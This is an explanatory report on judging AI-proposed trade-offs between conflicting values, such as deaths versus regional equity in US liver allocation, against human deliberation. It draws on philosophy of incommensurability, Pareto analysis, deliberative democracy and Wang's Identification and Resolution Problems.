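# Judging AI-proposed trade-offs between conflicting values against human deliberation

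## What makes objectives incommensurable, and what is a trade-off between them?

Many public decisions involve several objectives, and more of one often means less of another. A trade-off is a decision about how much of one objective to give up for how much of the other. When no common unit measures the two, as with lives saved and fairness between regions, the facts alone cannot determine which trade-off to make. People usually settle such questions through some form of deliberation, in which they exchange reasons and information before they decide together or state their judgment. AI systems now propose trade-offs too, and researchers have begun to test those proposals against the ones people reach. Whether an AI's proposal can be better, and how anyone could tell, depends first on why these decisions are difficult.

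### The liver-allocation case

The rule for allocating deceased donors' livers in the United States has to set how far an organ may travel. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients access to organs from anywhere in the country, which reduces inequality between regions. It also lengthens transport, raises the risk of damage while the organ is chilled without a blood supply, and costs more. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses this case to ask how much extra mortality a gain in geographic equity is worth.

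The evidence comes from a simulation. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, replayed US records from 2010 and 2011 (waiting lists, changes in patients' condition, organ arrivals) under hundreds of possible rules, with 20 runs for each. The rules fall into seven families. Some draw districts on the map and some draw circles around the donor hospital. One family puts the most urgent class of patients first and then ranks everybody else in the country by a single score:

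score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital

Here λ (lambda) is a number that the designer picks. At λ = 0, distance has no effect and the sickest patient comes first. A large λ keeps livers near where they were donated. Once somebody has set λ, the computer ranks the patients for each liver that arrives, without further human judgment. As Wang points out, the value trade-off has already been made by then, so the choice between rules is the one that needs thought.

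For each rule, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded deaths (on the waiting list, after removal from it and after transplant), the distance and hours of transport, and how much regions differ in how sick the typical patient is at transplant. A large difference means that patients in some places must get much sicker than patients elsewhere before they receive a liver. The simulation could eliminate any rule that did no better than another rule on any objective and worse on at least one. Among the remaining rules, every gain on one objective came with a loss on another, and the researchers left the choice to the policy community.

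In February 2020 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which is responsible for the US allocation rules, chose to replace its 11 regions with "acuity circles" of fixed radius around the donor hospital. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* says the aim was to even out how sick patients are when they receive a liver. It also describes the criticism that a circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while a circle of the same size around Salt Lake City covers mostly thinly populated country.

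### A missing unit and a missing ranking

Deaths and regional inequality are incommensurable objectives because no common measure fixes how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Both are expressed as numbers, which can wrongly suggest that such a measure exists. We can measure two sticks in the same unit and find that one is a foot longer than the other, or twice as long, but no similar unit converts a point of regional inequality into lives.

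A hard choice is a choice between two *options* when neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang takes the classic example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but tossing a coin would have been an odd way for him to decide, though not for someone indifferent between the options.

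Authors use "incommensurable" for both objectives and options. Wang applies it to options and denies that it describes objectives. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, also reserve it for pairs in which neither member is better and the two are not equally good, but note that other philosophers mean only the lack of a scale. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counts six uses of the word. She recommends keeping it for values that lack a common unit, and calling two options "incomparable" when no relation ranks them. Her division is more useful for judging proposals, because a missing unit and a missing ranking call for different remedies. From here on, this report uses "incommensurable" only for objectives, and calls a choice between two options hard when neither is better and they are not equally good.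 This definition leaves open whether such options stand in a fourth relation, such as the one Chang calls parity.

Some choices between incommensurable objectives are easy. Suppose a new liver allocation rule saved 200 lives a year but widened the gap between regions by a tenth of a percentage point. Almost everyone would accept it, even though hardly anyone could state an exchange rate between the two. Chang argues more generally that one thing can rank above another even when no unit measures the distance between them.

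Ranking the objectives in the abstract does not help much either. Life matters more than a good meal, but Chang describes an emergency doctor who could spend 20 hours a day saving lives, yet stops after 16 and uses some of the remaining time to eat well, without getting the values wrong. The comparison depends on how much of each value is at stake and on what the comparison is for. Chang insists that nothing is simply better than anything else, only better in some respect. One liver allocation rule can be better than another on mortality and worse on equity, and the difficulty arises in deciding which is the better policy overall.

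### The small-improvement test

A hard choice can look like a tie, since in both cases neither option comes out ahead. Philosophers separate them with the small-improvement test:

1. Take two options, X and Y, and judge that X is neither better nor worse than Y in the respect that matters.
2. Improve X slightly, to get X+, which is plainly better than X.
3. Ask whether X+ is better than Y.
4. If X and Y were equally good, anything better than X would also be better than Y. So if X+ does not beat Y, then X and Y were not equal, and the choice between them is hard.

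Joseph Raz's version, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither seems better, and the legal career then improves slightly, say through a small rise in salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the rise would make the legal career better, but to most people neither career seems better even then.

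The logic of the fourth step is sound, but the test depends on the judgments that go into it, and a critic can dispute those. Perhaps one career was better all along and nobody could see it, or perhaps "better" is a vague word with borderline cases. Philosophers defend both replies as part of a wider dispute about what hard choices are. The test is still useful in practice because it shows whether the people making a decision treat two options as interchangeable or as different in a way that a small bonus does not resolve.

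Uncertainty about the facts is a separate source of difficulty, and there is plenty of it in the liver case. *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation* models how patients change their willingness to accept an organ when the rules change. It concludes that acuity circles, the 2020 reform, led to more refused offers and less benefit from transplants than the previous policy, with about the same regional equity. If that is right, the reform reduced the benefit from transplants with little or no gain in equity, and we can see the problem without a theory of value. The finding depends on a model of behaviour, but the model's predictions fitted historical data better than the existing simulator's did. More evidence could confirm or overturn the finding.

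More evidence would not have helped Sartre's student in the same way. Suppose, as Wang does, that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. The choice would still be hard. A minority of philosophers hold that even this difficulty comes from hidden ignorance, but it would have to be ignorance about value, since by assumption the student has all the other facts.

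### Four invented rules

A small example with invented numbers makes the remaining terms exact. A transplant authority must adopt one of four rules, A to D, and wants to reduce two things, deaths per year and the regional gap in access (in percentage points). The last three columns give a combined score, explained below, and a lower score is better.

| Rule | Deaths a year | Regional gap | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 4 | Score at w = 8 |
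|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | **420** | 480 | 560 |
| B | 420 | 12 | 432 | **468** | 516 |
| C | 430 | 14 | 444 | 486 | 542 |
| D | 460 | 5 | 465 | 480 | **500** |

We can reject Rule C immediately because it results in ten more deaths than B and leaves the gap two points wider. An option is dominated when another option is better on at least one objective and at least as good on all the rest, so B dominates C. Anyone who cares only about these two objectives has a reason to prefer B to C, whatever importance they give to each.

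No such argument removes A, B or D. A has the fewest deaths and the widest gap, D has the most deaths and the narrowest gap, and B lies between them on both. These three options form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. Moving from A to B adds 20 deaths and narrows the gap by 8 points, or 2.5 deaths per point. Moving from B to D adds 40 deaths and narrows the gap by 7 points, or about 5.7 deaths per point.

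The usual way to pick from the front is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

score = deaths + w × gap

The weight w is the number of extra deaths a year that one would accept to narrow the gap by one point. A is better than B when 400 + 20w is less than 420 + 12w, which means w is below 2.5. B is better than D when 420 + 12w is less than 460 + 5w, which means w is below 40/7, or about 5.7. So A is best when w is below 2.5, B is best between 2.5 and about 5.7, and D is best above that, while C is not best at any weight.

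A weighted sum can also fail to select reasonable compromises. If B had resulted in 435 deaths instead of 420, it would still have been undominated, but no value of w would have made it the best option, because beating A would have required a w above about 4.4 and beating D would have required a w below about 3.6.

Better facts would change the thresholds for w. If B turned out to result in 412 deaths, the threshold for switching from A to B would be 1.5 instead of 2.5. But patient data don't show which side of a threshold w should be on. *Beyond generic principles*, a paper on the ethics of AI in transplantation, notes that machine-learning models predict outcomes more accurately than the classical medical scores. That accuracy improves the estimates of deaths, but it doesn't settle w. People may still know something about w without knowing its value. Someone who is sure that one point of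 equality is not worth five deaths has ruled out D but has not yet decided between A and B.

The small-improvement test applies here as well. Suppose a committee finds neither A nor D better, and is then offered A+, with 399 deaths and the same gap of 20 points. If A and D had been tied, saving one more life would make A+ better than D. If the committee still cannot rank A+ against D, it faces a hard choice. The formula cannot represent a hard choice, because for any fixed w it returns either a winner or an exact tie. Wang bases much of his case about optimising systems on this limit.

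Setting w therefore means stipulating a unit that the objectives do not provide. According to Chang, Aristotle denied that money measures all value but hinted that a stipulated currency might work well enough for practical purposes.

### Who proposes the trade-off

Some proposed trade-offs come from AI and related optimising software. The planned US score for allocating livers is a weighted sum of medical priority, the candidate's biology, access and ease of placement. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022) combined simulation with optimisation to search for weights that would reduce overall deaths. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) found the existing rule considerably worse than one that gives each heart to the patient who gains the most years of life from it. The paper then developed further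 rules that also account for future donors.

A rule can do well on a single measure, such as years of life gained, and still treat groups very differently. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) compares several heart transplant policies, including learned ones. The policies have similar results across all patients combined, but under every one of them patients with blood type AB have the highest transplant rates and patients with type O the lowest, partly because type O patients can receive only type O hearts. Language models can also propose trade-offs, either by recommending an option when asked or by drafting a compromise from what the members of a group have written.

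The other source is people who deliberate. Some are stakeholders, such as surgeons, hospitals and patients, who have something to gain or lose. OPTN (2023) reported on a "values prioritization exercise" that it had released with a call for public comment on the new liver score, and asked for further views on geographic equity and other points. Others belong to a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to learn about a public question, discuss it and advise on it. A mini-public might talk for several days before settling on rule B, which an optimiser picks instantly once somebody has given it w = 4.

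## Can one trade-off be better than another when the values share no scale?

Suppose the mini-public settles on rule B and an optimiser proposes rule D, which results in 40 more deaths a year than B but leaves the regional gap 7 points narrower. To call either rule better, we need an outcome standard or a procedural one. An outcome standard judges a decision by its content, whoever made it, while a procedural standard judges it by how people reached it. An AI's proposal can be judged better under an outcome standard, but perhaps never under a purely procedural one, however good its content.

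Any outcome standard must first specify the respect in which one option is supposed to be better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the covering consideration. For the liver rules, it might be "goodness as a national allocation policy". It can simply be a list of everything that matters to the choice, but the same list must apply to both options. Whoever writes the question therefore has some influence on the answer. If engineers tell an AI to minimise deaths while the organisers of a mini-public ask for a fair national policy, a test that counts only deaths penalises the mini-public for answering the question it was given.

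### Views on which there is always a ranking

Value monists hold that all values reduce to a single one, such as pleasure for Jeremy Bentham or happiness for John Stuart Mill. If they are right and the single value comes in units, then deaths and regional gaps are both amounts of it, and the weight w (the number of extra deaths worth accepting to narrow the gap by one point) is a fact to discover. We could then work out which rule is better and by how much. An optimiser with the right w would be the ideal way to judge trade-offs, and a mini-public would be a slow and noisy way to estimate w.

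According to Chang, most philosophers find monism implausible. Monism also doesn't guarantee a shared scale. She reports Michael Stocker's argument that even pleasure has aspects that don't reduce to one another, such as the sharp rush of hearing good news and the lazy calm of an afternoon on the beach.

Defenders of the epistemic view hold that one option is always better than the other, or the two are exactly equal, and that in apparently hard cases we don't know which. They can hold this without believing that there is only one value. Some rely on the logic of comparatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recent argument that, as a matter of logic, for any two things and any adjective, such as "tall" or "good", one thing is at least as tall or as good as the other. If the epistemic view is correct, the choice between A and D has a right answer, and an AI could be closer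 to it than a mini-public.

Chang argues against the epistemic view with two examples. In the first, you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. You have all the relevant facts and are the authority on how things taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of. In the second, an appointments committee must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writings. The members read everything, collect opinions from around the world, argue at length and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang argues that this work gives them positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. Anyone who thinks they are mistaken has to explain why careful people so often make this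 mistake.

The tea example is more convincing, but it is also the least like public policy, where nobody has that kind of authority. The liver question may therefore still have a best answer that we don't know, but we can't score proposals against an unknown answer.

### Incomparable, on a par or indeterminate

Joseph Raz gave the standard account of options that cannot be ranked in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As Constantinescu puts it in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011), it is false that X is better than Y, false that X is worse, and false that the two are equally good. Raz holds that choosing either option is still rational, because there are good reasons for each. If a mini-public adopts A, an AI proposes D, and Raz's account fits the pair, then neither the mini-public nor the AI has made a mistake, and neither proposal is better.

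Raz also thinks that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, they believe that companionship and money don't belong on one scale, which they can believe without thinking companionship is worth more. He thinks a person who lacks that belief isn't capable of this kind of companionship. By the same reasoning, a mini-public that refuses to say how many deaths a point of equality is worth may be expressing how its members value life. An AI that supplies the number would then be doing more than completing their task.

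Chang objects that incomparability is symmetric, while people's attitudes to friends and money are not. People refuse to sell a friendship but would gladly pay for one if they could, which suggests that they rank friendship far above money, at least up to some large sum. The same objection applies to lives. People who refuse to put a price on a life still want a safety rail that costs almost nothing, so they do compare lives with money in extreme cases.

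Chang's own position is that options can be comparable even when all three of Raz's denials hold. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, on the assumption that neither is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. The argument goes like this:

1. Make Michelangelo slightly worse in one respect, then slightly worse again, until you reach "Talentlessi", a very bad sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart.
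2. Mozart and Talentlessi are therefore comparable.
3. Go back up the series. Each step changes one respect by a small amount, and so small a change cannot make a comparable pair incomparable.
4. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

The same argument applies to the liver rules. If there were 600 deaths under A instead of 400, A would be worse than D on both objectives. It is hard to believe that, as we lowered the number back to 400 one death at a time, a single death would make the two rules incomparable.

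The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument works only because "comparable" is vague, just as the puzzle works only because "heap" is vague. Chang herself limits the argument to considerations that people can balance against each other. Suppose someone ranks states only by dominance, and compares two states in which two people's welfare levels are (10, 9) and (9, 10). Neither state ranks above the other, but giving the first person one more point in the second state makes it (10, 10), which beats (10, 9). A small step creates comparability in this case, so the argument fails.

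Parity matters for the comparison with AI because it allows reasoned disagreement about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang thinks that when the reasons we are given run out, we can create new reasons to stick with an option by committing ourselves to it. Two countries facing identical facts could therefore be justified in choosing differently, one adopting A and the other D. A researcher who counted an AI as wrong whenever it differed from one country's choice would be measuring whether the AI matched that country's commitment.

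John Broome (1997) explains the same cases by vagueness. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, he considers a government that can preserve a stretch of rainforest or open it to commercial exploitation. Exploitation is better if the economic benefits are enormous, and preservation is better if they are minute. Between these extremes there may be a zone where neither policy seems better. Raz would say that within this zone it is false that exploitation is better. Broome says it is neither true nor false, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

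Broome's argument depends on a "collapsing principle" that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better. He imagines naming a Canberra suburb after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one, with Exe and Wye as the candidates. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe. Broome thinks this could be obvious only if Exe was in fact greater.

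Now suppose that the zone in the rainforest example is as Raz describes but has a blurred upper edge. At that edge, it is false that preservation is better, but not false that exploitation is better. By the principle, exploitation is therefore better there, so the edge isn't blurred. Raz would need an exact sum of money at which exploitation stops being better, and Broome cannot believe in a boundary that nobody could detect.

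Broome's view still has a sharp boundary, though a milder one, between benefits for which the claim is true and benefits for which it is neither true nor false. He admits that this is paradoxical and defends it as the lesser evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, builds a formal model that allows both vagueness and real failures of ranking. Vagueness probably explains some apparently hard choices but not others.

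The difference between parity and vagueness matters in practice. Chang imagines Jack, who must sort a borderline bald man into a "bald" or "not bald" pile. Jack may toss a coin, and if Jill puts the man in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree. Chang denies that we can settle whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo by tossing a coin. If she is right about both cases, a designer may pick a weight arbitrarily within a vague range, but picking arbitrarily between options on a par doesn't settle which is better.

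### What a partial ranking rules out

Someone who doubts that all options can be ranked can still reject many proposals. Amartya Sen, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), distinguishes two standards for a justified choice. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. When some options can't be ranked against each other, an option can be maximal without being optimal. Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them. Both haystacks are maximal, though neither is optimal. Starving is not even maximal, because either haystack would be better.

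Sen also showed how to get a partial ranking out of rough agreement. As Broome describes the method, we may be unable to say exactly how much weight each person's good should have, yet agree on a range. We then rank the options under every combination of weights in the range, and count one option as better only if it comes out above the other every time. The method works for objectives as well as for people. Suppose the members of a transplant committee agree only that w lies between 2 and 5, and score the four invented rules at both ends (a lower score is better):

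| Rule | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 440 | 500 |
| B | 444 | 480 |
| C | 458 | 500 |
| D | 470 | 485 |

B scores better than C and D at both ends of the range, and because the scores are linear in w, it also scores better everywhere in between. A and B change places at w = 2.5, so they are unranked. Both are maximal, and no rule is optimal. This answers the question about the mini-public and the optimiser, since B is better than D even though nobody has agreed on an exchange rate. If the committee could narrow the range to between 3 and 5, B would also beat A and become optimal.

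A head-to-head comparison can miss this. Suppose the mini-public had chosen A instead. A and D are unranked, because A is better when w is below 4 and D is better when w is above 4, so a judge who looked only at those two proposals couldn't say which was better. But D is a worse choice than B, which was also available, while A is not worse than B. So it makes sense to check each proposal against the whole set of options as well as against its rival.

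Giving each option a range of scores and treating overlapping ranges as a hard choice would make some easy choices look hard. The ranges for A and the slightly improved A+ (399 deaths, same gap) would overlap too, although A+ is plainly better. Chang argues more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that intervals of value cannot represent parity, and gives a mathematical proof.

Many authors define dominance as being "better in one respect and *not worse* in the others", but the definition used here requires "at least as good" in the others. Hedden shows that the looser wording leads to circular rankings once some things are on a par. In an invented example, three regions can each receive a transplant centre of type P, a slightly better version P+, or a different type Q, which every region regards as on a par with both P and P+.

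| Plan | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P+ | P | Q |
| 2 | P | Q | P+ |
| 3 | Q | P+ | P |

Plan 1 is better than Plan 2 for Region 1 and not worse for the other two regions. Plan 2 is better than Plan 3 for Region 3 and not worse for the other two. Plan 3 is better than Plan 1 for Region 2 and not worse for the other two. A program that screened proposals by the looser rule would reject all three plans.

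Sen's standard has a problem when decisions repeat. Suppose a committee moves from A+ to D, and a year later from D to A. The standard permits each move because each is between unranked rules, but the committee has ended up with one more death a year and no gain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of this problem, Broome replies that this is acceptable only if the committee disowns its earlier decision, while Chang replies that a real commitment to D would have given the committee reasons to stay there. Either way, a series of decisions that are each defensible can add up to a bad policy, whether a committee or an AI makes them.

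### A cake, a trial and a gamble

A partial ranking eliminates C and D and leaves A and B. Someone still has to choose between them, and how people make that choice may matter in its own right. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished three relations between a procedure and a just result.

In *perfect procedural justice*, we know what the right result is independently of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to reach it. For example, people may want to divide a cake equally. If the person who cuts it takes the last piece, they will cut equal pieces.

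*Imperfect procedural justice.* A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if they committed the crime. Here, too, the right result doesn't depend on the procedure, but no set of legal rules always reaches it. A trial can convict an innocent person even when everybody follows the rules.

A series of fair bets is an example of pure procedural justice. No distribution of the money is right beforehand. Whatever distribution the bettors end up with is fair because they reached it through fair bets that they entered freely.

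If deliberation about livers resembles the trial, a mini-public can get the answer wrong and an AI can come closer to the right one. If it resembles the gamble, there is no right answer independent of the procedure, and the AI can at most predict what the people will decide. Even a perfect prediction would not make the result fair. Rawls insists that a fair procedure makes its result fair only when people actually carry it out, so someone who could have won my money in a fair bet isn't entitled to take it without the bet.

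Real deliberation seems to have features of both. A mini-public that chooses C or misreads the mortality figures has made a mistake, and an outsider can show this without knowing how the discussion went. If A and B are on a par or incomparable, an outsider cannot show that choosing one over the other is a mistake, and the members' choice of A after a fair discussion may be the best reason for adopting it. The more the facts and the agreed weights narrow the options, the more the decision resembles a trial and the more an optimiser can contribute.

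### Accuracy, authority and reasons

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) defends a position between the two models. Estlund argues that fairness can't be all that matters, because a coin toss is also fair, and a society that cared only about fairness could settle its laws by lot. People deliberate partly because they expect to do better than chance. He also rejects handing decisions to whoever knows best, because experts can be correct and still have no claim to obedience if other people have reasonable grounds for not accepting them as experts.

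Estlund calls his view "epistemic proceduralism". On this view, a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right and is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Like a jury's verdict, it can bind people even when it is mistaken. An AI could therefore do very well at finding the right answer and still propose something no one has to accept. Where two options are on a par, there is no right answer to find, so accuracy could only mean avoiding options that are worse than another available option.

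In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Jürgen Habermas counts a norm as valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Joshua Cohen requires an outcome to be one that equals could freely agree to on the basis of reasons. Neither expects discussion to remove every conflict. Habermas allows fair bargaining where interests really diverge, and Cohen allows a vote where no reason persuades everyone.

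If "could" is read literally, an AI's proposal can pass without any actual discussion, provided the reasons for it would convince free and equal people. But in earlier work on moral norms, Habermas required a real discussion, not one that a single person imagines, because the people affected are the ones who can correct a mistaken picture of their interests. An AI that simulates a debate between surgeons and rural patients has the same limitation as a person who imagines one. On this view, the proposal contributes to a discussion and gains support when actual people examine its reasons and accept them.

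### Is deliberation unbeatable by definition?

If a researcher treats a mini-public's decision as the correct answer and scores an AI by how close it comes, the AI can at best tie with the mini-public. A second mini-public would face the same limit, which is a good reason to think the scoring method is flawed. Two groups of citizens given the same briefing might choose different trade-offs, and each choice would be inferior by the other group's standard.

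One reply is to take as the standard what people would decide in an ideal discussion, with all the facts, unlimited time and an equal voice. Actual groups lack these conditions, so an AI might come closer to that decision than they do. This removes the circularity, but nobody can observe the ideal discussion, so whoever describes it can build in the conclusion, for instance by stipulating that ideal participants would care more about total deaths. And on Rawls's account of pure procedural justice, a discussion can make a result fair only if it is actually held.

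A more useful first step is to look for defects that don't depend on any view about deliberation. A proposal can rest on false figures, contradict a principle that its own supporters accept, or do worse than another option on every objective. Proposals from an AI and from human deliberation can both fail these tests. Often several proposals will pass, and someone will still have to judge between them.

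That judge can be a different group of people, who discuss both proposals without knowing who made them. They can prefer the AI's, so the first group can lose. Human deliberation is still the final standard, as a critic may point out, but the first group's proposal is now judged by other people rather than against itself. A critic who rejects even this needs another source of verdicts about value. The obvious candidate is a formula, which has the same defect in reverse, because if we define "better" as a lower weighted score, an optimiser that minimises the score wins by definition.

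The objection does succeed against anyone who thinks the procedure alone makes the group's decision right, just as a fair lottery makes its winner the rightful one. They can consistently say that an AI predicted the decision well or badly, but not that it found a better one.

| Position | What "better" means | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Full commensurability | More of the one underlying value | A defensible exchange rate and accurate forecasts |
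| Epistemic view | Higher in a ranking that we may not know | Indirect signs, such as a judge's record on questions with known answers |
| Raz | Higher in the ranking, where one exists | Reasons that defeat the rival option, such as dominance |
| Chang | Higher on a stated covering consideration; otherwise perhaps on a par | Informed judgments on that consideration, repeated after small improvements |
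| Broome, with Sen's range of weights | Higher under every admissible weight | Scores across the range, and arguments that narrow it |
| Pure procedure | The result of a fair procedure that people carried out | A record of how they decided |
| Estlund | Closer to the right answer; authority is a separate matter | Accuracy above chance, plus a procedure acceptable to all reasonable views |
| Habermas and Cohen | Supported by reasons that free and equal people could accept | Whether the reasons survive discussion among those affected |

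## How do AI systems choose between conflicting values?

If an AI proposes rule D and a mini-public proposes rule B, it helps to know how the AI arrived at D. Some systems calculate a weighted score. Others find the Pareto front and leave people to choose from it, and a language model can recommend an option when someone asks. All of these methods require a trade-off between the objectives at some stage, but they differ in when it is made and who controls it.

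### Weights set by engineers or learned from choices

A self-driving car has to balance safety against progress, comfort and energy use throughout a trip. In the standard design that Wang describes, the planning software gives each candidate path a single score, a weighted sum of terms for these objectives, and picks the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and they don't claim that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk on the road.

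Designers can also infer weights from people's choices. Someone who picks liver rule B over both A and D behaves as if the weight w on the regional gap lies between 2.5 and about 5.7. More choices narrow the range. Some systems learn a whole allocation rule from votes, and developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which answer is better.

Wang objects that a choice doesn't show why it was made. A tourist who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have found neither better and picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only by thinking it over. The record looks the same in each case, so a program that learns from it can wrongly infer a value from an arbitrary pick. Researchers could add "neither is better, but they are not equal" to the possible answers, but Wang doubts that most respondents could tell this apart from being unsure or indifferent.

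### Handing people a Pareto front

Bertsimas and colleagues identified the Pareto front and left the choice of liver allocation rule to the policy community. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that stopping there only defers the problem. To act, a system must select one option from the front, through an implicit weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision, and he thinks human decisions on every case do not scale. Scale is a serious problem for software that moderates millions of posts, but much less so for a transplant authority, which chooses a rule once and then applies it to every liver.

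### Asking a language model

A language model can recommend an existing option or suggest a new one. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), which tests the ability to suggest new options, added compromises and reframed options to 307 moral dilemmas. Both people and models consistently preferred the compromises. Alternatives written by models generally scored higher on quality than those written by people, but there was a trade-off between quality and practical feasibility. A new liver rule that matched A on deaths and D on the gap would resolve the conflict, if it could work.

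Developers also use language models as AI mediators, which draft a common position from what the members of a group have written. RAND, a nonprofit policy research institution, has tried a method that needs no group. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) applies it to a strategy for reducing violent crime. The method borrows from metaheuristics, which are algorithms that search for a good solution through a series of small improvements:

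1. The prompt describes the policy's objectives, the resources available, the risks and a set of virtual stakeholders.
2. The virtual stakeholders assess the current draft against their main concerns and suggest changes.
3. The model accepts the changes that improve the overall satisfaction of the requirements and writes a new draft.
4. The virtual stakeholders assess the new draft, and the cycle repeats.

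These stakeholders are persona agents, which are language models instructed to speak as a particular kind of person. The trade-off arises in the third step. Starting from liver rule C, the model could move to B without controversy, because B dominates C. But if it moved from B to D, the agent playing a rural patient would approve and the agent playing a surgeon would object, so "overall satisfaction" would depend on a weight that nobody has stated.

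RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a very small pilot in which an AI model drafted a crime strategy. RAND itself judged the strategy much more detailed and better aligned with evidence than another AI draft, the model's answer to a simple request. RAND recommends using such drafts only to start a discussion among people, where it considers them better than a blank page.

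### The Identification Problem

Wang argues that AI systems built as optimisers cannot tell a hard choice from a tie or a clear preference, which he calls the Identification Problem. Decision theory usually assumes *completeness*, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. A hard choice violates this assumption, but a system that ranks options by a single score always satisfies it, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal.

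A Pareto front doesn't require completeness, but the presence of two options on it doesn't show that the choice between them is hard. Both can be on the front even when one is obviously better. In Wang's example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, neither option dominates if cake counts as an objective at all. Two options that someone values exactly equally can also both be on the front.

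Measures of a system's uncertainty have the same weakness. *Policy entropy* is high when a system assigns similar probabilities to several actions. A 50/50 split could reflect missing information, a tie or a hard choice, and the entropy is the same in each case.

Wang gives two reasons why this limitation matters even if an AI's proposals are good. First, he imagines ethicists who are all certain that no single precise weighting of efficiency and fairness is correct. An optimiser would still act on one, so it would be misaligned with them despite their agreement. Second, he thinks we would distrust a version of Sartre's student who found his choice easy, and might distrust an AI for the same reason. The second argument is weaker, because a proposal can be good even if whoever made it found the choice easy. Wang also concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software with the same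 limitation.

As a remedy, he suggests an ensemble of several scoring models with slightly different weights. As in Sen's method, the system would rank one option above another only if every model did. The proposal builds on a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which a choice is hard when it is permissible to prefer either option. If one scoring model uses w = 2 and another uses w = 5, the first ranks A above D and the second ranks D above A, so the system reports a hard choice. If A improves to 399 deaths, the two models still rank the options differently. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single score can do.

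Wang has not built the ensemble, and someone would still have to decide which weights are permissible. The ensemble would also have the kind of sharp boundary that Broome finds hard to believe in, since the two models give different answers with 386 deaths under A but both select A with 384.

The ensemble also would not distinguish a hard choice from ignorance about the weights w. Engineers already use *robust optimisation*, which checks a decision against a range of weights on the assumption that one of them is correct. Wang assumes that none is uniquely correct. Both assumptions lead to the same calculation in the liver example, so the designer's interpretation of the weights determines whether disagreement means that the choice is hard or that the correct weights are unknown. Still, the ensemble is made of optimisers, which suggests that the Identification Problem applies to systems with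 one score, not to optimisation in general.

### The Resolution Problem

Suppose the ensemble works and identifies A and D as a hard choice. To resolve it, in Wang's sense, an agent that has no preference must form one through deliberation, without learning new facts. Tossing a coin selects an option but leaves the agent with no preference. Switching off all but one of the scoring models also selects an option without resolving the choice in this sense.

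People can reconsider their goals and reorder their priorities. If Sartre's student had decided after long thought to join the Free French, he would have made himself into a somewhat different person. Wang claims, based on expert opinion rather than proof, that no known technology lets an AI revise its own objectives in a comparable way. Some systems modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but they do so under learning rules that people wrote for their own purposes. A critic could reply that people didn't choose the dispositions they deliberate with either. Wang answers that human self-revision, though subject to outside influences, usually doesn't serve the purposes of a higher authority. That is a difference in autonomy, but it is less clear whether it affects the quality of the result.

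If a mini-public adopts A after a long discussion and a machine picks A at random, the rule, the deaths and the gap are the same, so a standard based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two proposals. The Resolution Problem matters more if Chang is right that commitment creates new reasons, because a machine's arbitrary pick would create none.

Wang leaves open whether engineers should try to build machines that can resolve hard choices. A system that revises its own objectives would be harder to control and explain, and perhaps people should keep some trade-offs for themselves. The argument for building such machines is that a random pick partly disconnects a choice from the agent's internal states, and an AI would have to be able to resolve a hard choice before we could hold it accountable for one. Wang admits, though, that most philosophers doubt AI can be accountable at all.

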